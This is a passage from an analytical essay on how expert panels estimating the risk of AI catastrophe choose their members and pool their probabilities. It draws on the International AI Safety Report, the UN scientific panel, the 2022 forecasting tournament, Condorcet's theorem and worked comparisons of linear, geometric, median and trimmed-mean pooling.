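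According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The procedures for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the Chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appoint the writers and senior advisers. These procedures call for experts "across a breadth of views" but set no quota for optimists or pessimists, and they let nations nominate whom they like. The 2026 edition's description of its contributors also has no criterion about views on risk.

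The result was still a mixed group. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who is known for doubting such warnings. But the mix depended on the Chair's judgement, and a different Chair could have appointed a more one-sided group under the same rules.

The procedures also require the report to state where and why experts disagree. If the advisory panel cannot reach consensus, the Chair makes the final decision, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. This protects minority views from being left out, but it lets one person decide which view gets most of the text.

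Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow down or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. They illustrate this range with four OECD scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration, and also use forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. On jobs, they report that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect much lower employment and wages.

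This avoids presenting a compromise that nobody believes. However, the summary gives neither a probability for each path nor the number of experts who favour it. A minister who reads that progress could slow, continue or accelerate may assume that the three are about equally likely, or may pick the one that suits the budget. Under Keith's approach, each expert or camp would give its own probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to this than the summary does when it published separate figures for each camp in its 2023 debate.

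### The United Nations panel

The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose founding rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not cover military uses of AI. The Secretary-General recommended them after an open call, using these criteria:

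- outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and an interdisciplinary perspective
- balance between regions and between men and women
- candidates from countries at different levels of technological development
- at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees

Candidates also had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. None of the criteria concerns a candidate's views on how dangerous AI is, so a panel of 40 optimists or 40 pessimists would have satisfied them.

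UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the panel's members came from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed. But the Trump administration was concerned about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

The panel published its first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The members promise a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that evaluates data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. Much like the standard for seismic evaluators, this applies to how each member should reason and does not specify how many seats each camp should have.

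The panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, and it does so for some questions. On employment, it compares a relative decline of about 15% among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. It takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. On catastrophe, the executive summary contains only the statement that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members express broad agreement with the findings as a whole but need not endorse every point, so a reader cannot tell whether all 40 accept that statement, or whether those who do would put the chance at 1% or 20%.

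Agreement between the two bodies is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because their membership overlaps. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel.

### What separate reporting leaves undecided

Organisers who don't combine the answers still have to choose whom to ask, and they can leave out experts with intermediate views as easily as the organisers of a two-camp panel can. The American complaint about the UN panel was about how its members were selected, so no way of reporting their opinions would have answered it.

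Reporting by camp also pools answers within each camp. The figures from the 2023 debate, for example, are each camp's median, although the pessimists' answers varied widely. If the panel is small, organisers can avoid this by printing every expert's answer. With several hundred experts, they have to group the answers, and the boundaries they draw affect which disagreements a reader notices.

Some readers will average the two camps' figures themselves, without having to defend the weights they use. Those who take the midpoint of 1% and 20% will get 10.5%, the balanced panel's result, even though the organisers never endorsed it. If the organisers print the number of experts behind each figure, readers may weight the camps by size and get 4.8%.

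The most serious difficulty is that a decision may require one number. Suppose a regulator must intervene if the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, and the two camps disagree about whether it is. Intervening when either camp's estimate reaches 10% lets the pessimists decide every such case, while requiring both estimates to reach it lets the optimists decide. Keith wrote that the alternatives to combining are "usually" more appropriate for the real audience, so his position allows for a decision maker who has to act on a single estimate.

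Even then, the analyst can leave the choice of weights to the regulator and show which weights would put the combined risk over the limit. With the formula above, the combined risk reaches 10% when *w* is 9/19, or about 47%. The regulator should therefore intervene if the pessimists' model has at least a 47% chance of being correct, assuming that one of the two models is. That is still hard to judge, but the regulator can explain its judgement in public, and critics can see which number to dispute.

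## Whether the size of a camp is evidence that it is right

A regulator who will act only if the pessimists' model has at least a 47% chance of being correct has to estimate that chance. If the invented field's split of eighty optimists to twenty pessimists is evidence about the risk, a panel with five of each discards that evidence, but if it isn't, a proportional panel gives the optimists extra influence for no good reason. Keith denied that a view's share of experts is proportional to its chance of being correct, but that leaves open whether the share is evidence at all.

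### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each member votes independently with the same probability *p*, above one half, of choosing correctly. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

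If three voters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With five voters the figure is 68%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

The regulator already knows how the vote went and wants to know what the split implies. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and *a* experts choose one while *b* choose the other, the odds in favour of the first answer are

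(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*a* − *b*).

If *p* is 60%, a vote of eight to two gives odds of about 11 to 1, and a vote of eighty to twenty gives about 37 billion to 1. Nobody should believe odds that high on a disputed question, which is a sign that real experts do not meet the theorem's conditions.

The odds depend on the difference between the number of experts on each side. A field split 530 to 470 gives the same odds as one split 80 to 20, because the margin is sixty in both, even though the majority's share in the first is only 53%. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the proportional panel's weights of 80% and 20%. If each expert is right just 51% of the time, an 80 to 20 split still gives odds of 11 to 1 for the optimists, which leaves the pessimists' model with a chance of about 8% and puts the overall risk at 2.6%. Someone who accepts both of Condorcet's conditions should favour the majority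 even more than a proportional panel does.

Condorcet's theorem also does not fit AI forecasts exactly, because it assumes that voters choose between two answers, whereas AI experts give probabilities. The calculation therefore treats each expert as voting for one of two models of AI and assumes that one of the models is correct.

The competence condition is also a serious obstacle. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time in a group of three and only about 2% of the time in a group of 101. In that case, the size of a camp is evidence against its view. Experts can do worse than a coin toss when most of them rely on the same misleading precedent, such as a long history of exaggerated claims about AI. Nobody has a record of past verdicts on AI catastrophe from which to estimate *p*.

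### What a follower's opinion adds

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examines the independence condition in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), a paper on how a layperson should choose between rival experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They would agree with the guru whether the guru was right or wrong, so their agreement isn't evidence either way.

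If a guru is right 60% of the time, the guru's opinion favours a claim by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. When a hundred loyal followers repeat it, the odds are still 1.5 to 1. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, replied in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that dependence is rarely total. People who take a belief from someone else usually have reasons for trusting that person, and may stop believing them if they contradict other things they know. A machine-learning researcher who learned about AI risk from a famous colleague has probably still checked the colleague's reasoning against their own experience.

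Even weak checking can add up. Suppose that each follower always agrees with the guru when the guru is right, and catches one in ten of the guru's mistakes. One follower's agreement then multiplies the odds that the guru is right by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agreement of twenty followers who check independently multiplies them by about 8. But if all twenty look for the same kind of mistake, they will catch and miss the same ones, and their agreement will be no stronger evidence than one follower's. Lackey's point therefore shows that numbers can count as some evidence, but how much depends on whether the followers have different ways of finding errors.

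### Shared influences on AI experts

People in either camp may share their colleagues' mistakes. Optimists may have learned the same methods in the same university departments, and many work for companies that profit from AI. Pessimists may have started from the same few books and essays, depend on the same small group of funders, and have most of their friends in the same circle. Someone who changes sides may also lose work, funding or friends.

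Statisticians have a simple formula for the effect of shared errors on an average. If the errors of *n* experts have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.1, eighty optimists are worth nine independent experts and twenty pessimists are worth about seven. No camp could be worth more than ten, however large it became. If the correlation is 0.3 among the optimists and 0.1 among the pessimists, the optimists are worth only three, so the smaller camp has more independent evidence behind it. These correlations are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

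Organisers could get a rough idea of how independently the experts formed their views by asking each one which papers, experiments and people most influenced their estimate. If sixty of the eighty optimists named the same argument, a reader could assess that argument instead of treating their agreement as sixty separate pieces of evidence.

A field can also end up with a majority view because of who chooses to join it, without any new evidence. In a hypothetical class of 1,000 graduates, 50 already worry about AI. If 25 of them and 10 of the others take jobs in AI safety, 71% of the new safety researchers are worried on their first day, compared with 5% of the class. The same process can lower the share of worried people at companies that build AI, if worried graduates refuse to work there. The worried researchers may have had good reasons before they joined, but their share of the field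 mostly reflects who wanted to work in it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together more specialists and proven forecasters than the later debate between eleven optimists and eleven pessimists. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological risks. An overview co-written by the Forecasting Research Institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its results include answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two figures are probably swapped.

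The participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams with members of their own group, joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally reviewed the work of other teams. The institute offered prizes for good written explanations. It could not reward people for being right about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting how the other experts and superforecasters will answer.

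"Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause each of them:

| Event and deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
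| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

About thirty AI experts answered, so their medians come from far fewer people than the superforecasters'. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'.

The researchers also grouped participants by their answers, calling the third with the highest estimates of the risk of extinction from AI "AI-concerned" and the third with the lowest "AI-skeptic". The groups' median estimates were 7.5% and 0.01%, a ratio of 750. Sorting people by their answers guarantees a gap between the groups, so the ratio describes how widely the answers were spread and is not evidence that the field contains two separate camps.

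Expectations about the arrival of AI explain only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, when participants assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour) would exist by 2070, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

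The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds over months of discussion, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing subtle clues about the future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little fear of soon being proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the distant future.

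If this explanation is right, a camp's members may be adding arguments for a view they already held, and counting them overstates the evidence. But superforecasters can look for confirmation too, so the explanation doesn't tell us who is right. Another possible explanation is that participants hadn't heard the best arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But participants in the institute's 2023 debate on AI had much more time to consider each other's arguments, and they barely converged either.

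### How independent were the participants?

The forecasters in the tournament may not have reached their views independently. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in it consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Attending a meetup does not make someone a follower in Goldman's sense, but it suggests that many of the experts had heard the same arguments among the same people. The superforecasters had a similar problem. The institute describes them as a relatively small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

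Recruitment and dropout may have narrowed the range of views further. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The institute did not claim that those who signed up were representative of experts in their fields.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, discusses one possible reason, which is that people differ in how fragile they think the world is, whatever the threat. The more this general outlook determines an estimate for AI, the less information the estimate contains about AI itself.

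The wording of a question can push everyone's answer in the same direction. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that. If asking for a percentage inflates every expert's answer, asking a thousand more experts will not correct the error.

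*The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's response to the tournament on Astral Codex Ten, shows how hard it is to decide how much weight these opinions deserve. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's median. He could not dismiss the participants as foolish or badly motivated, and he felt some pull to defer to them. But McCluskey's account of the discussions included arguments that Alexander already considered weak, so he gave the participants' estimate less weight. He lowered his own to between 20% and 25%. People who can examine the experts' reasons have less need to count the experts, but they may dismiss good reasons because they dislike the conclusion.

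### What had come true by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, many more than McCluskey's 59, probably because it treats each deadline as a separate question.

AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the groups had assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

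| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But forecasting questions can duplicate one another, just as experts' opinions can, and rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four results. Counted as one surprise, the results favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

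The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

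The follow-up also gives some support to treating a camp's size as evidence. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual forecast by about one standard deviation. Combining forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person but not an error that most people share, and both groups' medians still underestimated AI. A simple rule that extended existing trends did at least as well as the combined forecasts.

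Participants' short-term accuracy did not help choose between high and low estimates of long-run risk. The institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence of whose long-term estimates deserve more trust. Because accuracy was measured on only 38 questions across several subjects, a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

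### Weighting experts by performance

Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their answers to test questions (the seed variables), is an alternative to counting heads. Cooke and Goossens describe its calibration score as a statistical test of whether the true values fall into an expert's four intervals in the expected shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If *N* is the number of test questions, *sᵢ* the share of true values that fell in interval *i*, and *pᵢ* the share that should have, the analyst calculates

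2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*).

The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

The following invented experts each answer twenty test questions.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
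|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 71% |
| B | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 28% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3.0 | 0.03% |

Expert C has the highest information score because C's ranges are the narrowest, but half of the true values fall outside them, so C has almost no influence. In practice the analyst would probably set a cut-off that excludes C. Cooke and Goossens explain that large changes in an expert's answers change the information score only modestly but the calibration score sharply. Calibration therefore has the larger effect on an expert's weight, which is the product of the two scores, and an expert cannot gain much influence by sounding certain. Cooke and Goossens also design the weights so that experts maximise their expected weight, in the long run, by giving their honest opinions.

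The number of seats still matters under performance weighting. If eight optimists and two pessimists all get the same score, the pessimists have 20% of the weight and the average is again 4.8%. If each pessimist scores three times as high as each optimist, the pessimists have 6/14 of the weight, or 43%, and the average rises to 9.1%. Organisers who use Cooke's method therefore have to decide how many of each to invite, although high scores can partly make up for a lack of seats.

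### The shortage of test questions for AI catastrophe

General knowledge questions are unsuitable as seed variables for AI catastrophe. Cooke and Goossens cite studies in which performance on "almanac" questions did not predict performance in the expert's own field. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) attribute the difficulty of judging existential risk to slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Predictions of AI test scores are easy to check, but the tournament gives no evidence that people who predict them well are better judges of extinction risk.

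Optimists and pessimists also make similar forecasts on many near-term questions, so the outcomes do little to show which camp is right. The tournament's researchers found surprisingly high agreement between the participants most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. In quiet periods, people who usually expect continuity score well on such questions. That habit helps with most forecasts, but it may mislead them about an unprecedented event.

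Testing forecasts of small probabilities also takes many questions. If an expert gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens, that is only modest evidence that the expert is too pessimistic, because this would happen about 5% of the time even if every estimate were right. Distinguishing experts who say 1% from experts who say 0.1% therefore takes hundreds of comparable events. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger acknowledges that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

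Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the optimists were right. They give that outcome a probability of 99% and the pessimists give it 80%, so it would favour the optimists by only about 1.24 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the pessimists by 20 to 1, but it would come too late for organisers to adjust the weights.

Organisers could test how well participants predict one another's answers, since those answers are available immediately. The participants who did this best in the tournament gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for sixteen superforecasters and 0.24% for five experts. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They may have known their friends' opinions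 without knowing more about AI. Giving them extra weight for this would reward them for sharing a social circle, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Some of the tournament's other questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either answer would concern the technology's arrival, which most participants in both groups already expected by 2100. The groups disagreed much more about whether it would then kill everyone.

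## How seats become a number when one camp greatly outnumbers the other

No track record yet shows whose estimates of AI catastrophe deserve more weight, so organisers who want a single figure need some other basis for choosing how to combine the answers. The examples so far have mostly used a simple average. Forecasters also use several other rules, which give results from 1% to 4.8% for a panel of eight optimists and two pessimists. The choice of rule can change the result as much as the choice between a proportional and a balanced panel.

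### Four ways to combine ten answers

In the formulas below, *pᵢ* is the probability that expert *i* gives and *wᵢ* is that expert's weight. The weights add up to 1.

In symbols, the linear pool is

*L* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*.

The median is the middle answer or, if the number of experts is even, the point halfway between the two middle answers.

To find a trimmed mean, the analyst sorts the *n* answers, removes the *k* lowest and the *k* highest, and averages the remaining *n* − 2*k*. This stops one careless or extreme answer from distorting the result.

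The geometric mean of odds, or geometric pool for short, works with odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The analyst averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, then converts the result back to a probability *G*:

ln *O* = Σ *wᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)), and *G* = *O* / (1 + *O*).

An optimist's log odds are ln(1/99) = −4.595 and a pessimist's are ln(1/4) = −1.386. With eight optimists and two pessimists, the average is 0.8 × (−4.595) + 0.2 × (−1.386) = −3.953. This corresponds to odds of 0.0192 and a probability of 1.9%.

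### What happens as the pessimists' share grows

Let *f* be the pessimists' share of the weight. The linear pool is then

*L* = 1% + *f* × 19%,

so each seat in ten that goes to a pessimist instead of an optimist adds 1.9 percentage points. The log odds of the geometric pool also follow a straight line:

ln *O* = −4.595 + 3.209*f*.

Here each extra seat for a pessimist multiplies the odds by about 1.38. Because the odds start low, the first pessimist raises the probability only from 1% to 1.4%.

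The median is 1% when pessimists have fewer than half the seats and 20% when they have more than half. At exactly half, it is 10.5%, midway between the two, though nobody on the panel has an estimate between 1% and 20%.

Dropping the highest and lowest answers removes one seat from each camp, so the smaller camp loses a larger share of its influence. If pessimists are a fraction *f* of a panel of ten and each camp has at least one member, they hold (10*f* − 1)/8 of the remaining seats, so two pessimists in ten become one in eight.

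| Pessimists among ten | Linear pool | Median | Trimmed mean (one from each end) | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 1% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 1% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 8.6% | 1% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 20% | 12.9% | 6.5% |

Seating eight optimists and two pessimists and taking the simple average gives 4.8%, and so does seating five of each and taking the geometric mean of their odds. Two organisers who disagree about seating could therefore publish the same number, and a reader needs to know the averaging rule as well as the seating to interpret either result.

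The first row shows a danger of trimming. The only pessimist gives the highest answer, so trimming removes the whole minority. It also removes an optimist, but eight others give the same answer. With eight optimists and two pessimists, trimming two answers from each end also gives 1%. Trimming would have kept the lone expert from moving the mean in the Livermore earthquake study, but it removes an extreme answer whether it comes from a mistaken expert or the only representative of a camp.

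Analysts with a long record of outcomes can use it to choose how much to trim. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025), a paper on forecasting financial losses, does this for 90 forecasting methods at 1,800 dates for the FTSE 100 share index. For two versions of the trimmed mean, the best amount of trimming was so small that the result was close to a simple average. An AI panel has no such record, but organisers who want to represent the whole field should at least trim fewer answers from each end than the smaller camp has seats.

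The choice of rule can also determine whether a regulator acts. If the limit is a 10% chance of catastrophe, the pessimists need five of the ten seats to reach it under the linear pool, the median or the trimmed mean, but eight under the geometric pool. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that for two equally weighted reports, the simple average and the geometric pool are always on the same side of 50%, so either rule can be used to decide whether an event is more likely than not. But regulators of catastrophic risks set their limits far below 50%, where the two rules can lead to opposite decisions.

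### Which camp has more influence on the result

In the linear pool of eight optimists and two pessimists, the pessimists supply 4 of the 4.8 percentage points. If all eight optimists lower their estimates a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool falls only to 4.0%. It cannot fall below 4% unless the pessimists lower their estimates too. The same change by the optimists lowers the geometric pool from 1.9% to about 0.05%.

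These differences also affect how far a single expert can move the result by exaggerating. One pessimist who answers 99% instead of 20% raises the linear pool from 4.8% to 12.7%, but the geometric pool only from 1.9% to 3.4%. An optimist who answers one in a billion instead of 1% lowers the linear pool only to 4.7%, but cuts the geometric pool to 0.38%. One participant in the 2023 debate between eleven optimists and eleven pessimists started with an estimate of one in a billion. The estimate may have been sincere, but an organiser who uses the geometric pool has to be sure that the expert can tell one in a billion from one in a million.

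An answer of zero has an even larger effect. Its odds are zero, so the geometric pool is zero too, even if the other nine experts all say 90%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasts by language models, follows this convention. Its pooled forecast is zero if any forecast is zero and none is one, one if any is one and none is zero, and 0.5 if both extremes appear. Tammet and colleagues point out that the formula gives zero divided by zero in that last case, so 0.5 is the analyst's choice.

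Organisers could replace each zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. If one of the eight optimists answers zero, the geometric pool is 0.76% if the organiser substitutes one in a million and 0.38% with one in a billion. On a panel of ten, every thousandfold reduction in the substitute for one zero roughly halves the result. It would be better to ask the expert for the smallest probability they would defend, since someone who writes "0%" may only mean that the risk is too small to worry about. A panel can also avoid the problem by using the median or the trimmed mean, because a zero then counts only as the lowest answer.

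The final medians from the 2023 debate, which the Forecasting Research Institute gives as 20% for the pessimists and 0.12% for the optimists, show how much the rule matters when the camps are far apart:

| Pessimists' share of the weight | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 0.35% |

The highest figure is almost thirty times the lowest. Switching between equal and proportional weights changes the result by a factor of 2.5 under the linear pool and about 5 under the geometric pool. Switching between the two pools changes it by a factor of 6 at equal weights and 12 at proportional weights. For camps this far apart, the choice of pooling rule matters more than the allocation of seats.

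The median of all 22 individual answers at the end of the debate was 2.2%, halfway between the highest optimist's 2% and the lowest pessimist's 2.4%. The mean was 12.1%. The median of a balanced panel therefore depends on two people, the most worried optimist and the least worried pessimist. If that pessimist had answered 10% instead of 2.4%, the median would have been 6%.

### What each rule assumes about the disagreement

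Tammet and colleagues work out when each rule gives exactly the right probability, and check this with simulations of two sources. Averaging is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In their example, someone asks a question about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. A claim is 30% likely to be true of one city and 80% likely to be true of the other. If both meanings are equally likely, the claim is 55% likely to be true, which is the average.

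Optimists and pessimists fit this description if they hold rival models of AI, one of which must be correct, and each camp's weight is the probability that its model is correct. The geometric pool gives strange results by this standard. On the balanced panel it gives 4.8%, which is right only if the pessimists' model has a 20% chance of being correct, even though the pessimists hold half the weight. For eight optimists and two pessimists it gives 1.9%, which implies a chance of about 5%. If those optimists lower their estimates to 0.01%, the implied chance drops to 0.2%. It is hard to see why more extreme optimists should make the pessimists' model so much less likely.

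The geometric pool is also exact when two experts start from even odds, have independent evidence, and both report double the log odds their evidence justifies. For example, if each has evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1 but reports 16 to 1, averaging their log odds gives 16 to 1, which is the correct result of combining their evidence (4 × 4). The pool is also exact when both experts repeat the same evidence, but they would then give the same probability, so this case does not describe a panel split between 1% and 20%.

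If experts with independent evidence report it accurately, neither kind of averaging is right. For two such experts who started from the same probability π, Tammet and colleagues give the combined odds as

*O* = *O*₁ × *O*₂ × (1 − π) / π.

If two experts start at 50% and each moves to 80% because of evidence the other hasn't seen, their combined estimate should be 94%. For an optimist at 1% and a pessimist at 20% who both started at 5%, it should be 4.6%. If they both started at 50%, the combined estimate is only 0.25%, lower than either of their own, because both have found evidence against a catastrophe. Organisers could ask each expert where they started and why they moved. But optimists and pessimists on AI probably started from different probabilities, and they have read many of the same papers, so this formula doesn't fit them well either.

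Another objection to the geometric pool is that its results do not add up. *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises this in an argument for the simple average, which begins with someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know whom to trust. The problem is easy to see if a panel divides catastrophe into two mutually exclusive kinds, with equal weight for an optimist and a pessimist:

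| Catastrophe caused by | Optimist | Pessimist | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.9% | 1% | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 19% | 9.55% | 1.5% |
| Either (sum of the rows above) | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Either (pooled as one question) | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% |

Although each expert's answers are consistent, the geometric pool gives 4.8% if the organiser asks about catastrophe as a whole and 2.5% if the organiser asks about the two kinds separately and adds the pooled answers. The linear pool gives 10.5% both times. The discrepancy matters for AI because studies often break the risk into parts.

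The linear pool has a different inconsistency when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test gives a result that everyone considers three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not. Each expert should then multiply their odds of catastrophe by three. On the balanced panel, the geometric pool rises from 4.8% to 13.1% whether the experts update before the organiser pools their answers or the organiser updates the pooled figure. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The linear pool gives 22.9% if the experts update first and 26.0% if the organiser updates the pooled figure.

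If the camps represent rival models, the organiser can remove this inconsistency by updating the camps' weights. The pessimists considered a catastrophe more likely, so they also considered the test result more likely, and their model deserves more weight once that result occurs. Bayes' rule raises their weight from 50% to about 58%, which brings the average of the updated answers to 26.0% also. The geometric pool has no equally simple way to make its parts add up. The linear pool is therefore easier to defend when the camps disagree about how AI works, as long as the organiser can justify the weights.

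### Equal seats with proportional weights

An organiser can choose the seats to suit the discussion and then weight the answers when combining them. If the panel should represent a field, each seat's weight is its camp's share of the field divided by the number of seats the camp holds. With five seats per camp, each optimist gets a weight of 0.8/5 = 0.16 and each pessimist 0.2/5 = 0.04. These weights return the linear pool to 4.8% and the geometric pool to 1.9%. The organiser can also use a weighted median, which is found by putting the answers in order and adding up their weights until the total passes one half. The answer at that point is 1%.

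Pollsters do the same when they interview a larger share of a small group than of the rest of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. A pollster who wants to know more about the group might interview 300 of its members and 700 other people. To estimate the opinion of the whole population, the pollster counts each group member's answer about an eighth as much as anyone else's.

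On an expert panel, this can even improve the estimate of the field's average. If *a* optimists and *b* pessimists represent shares 1 − *f* and *f* of the field, and their individual answers have variances *s*ₒ² and *s*ₚ², the weighted average has a variance of

(1 − *f*)² *s*ₒ² / *a* + *f*² *s*ₚ² / *b*.

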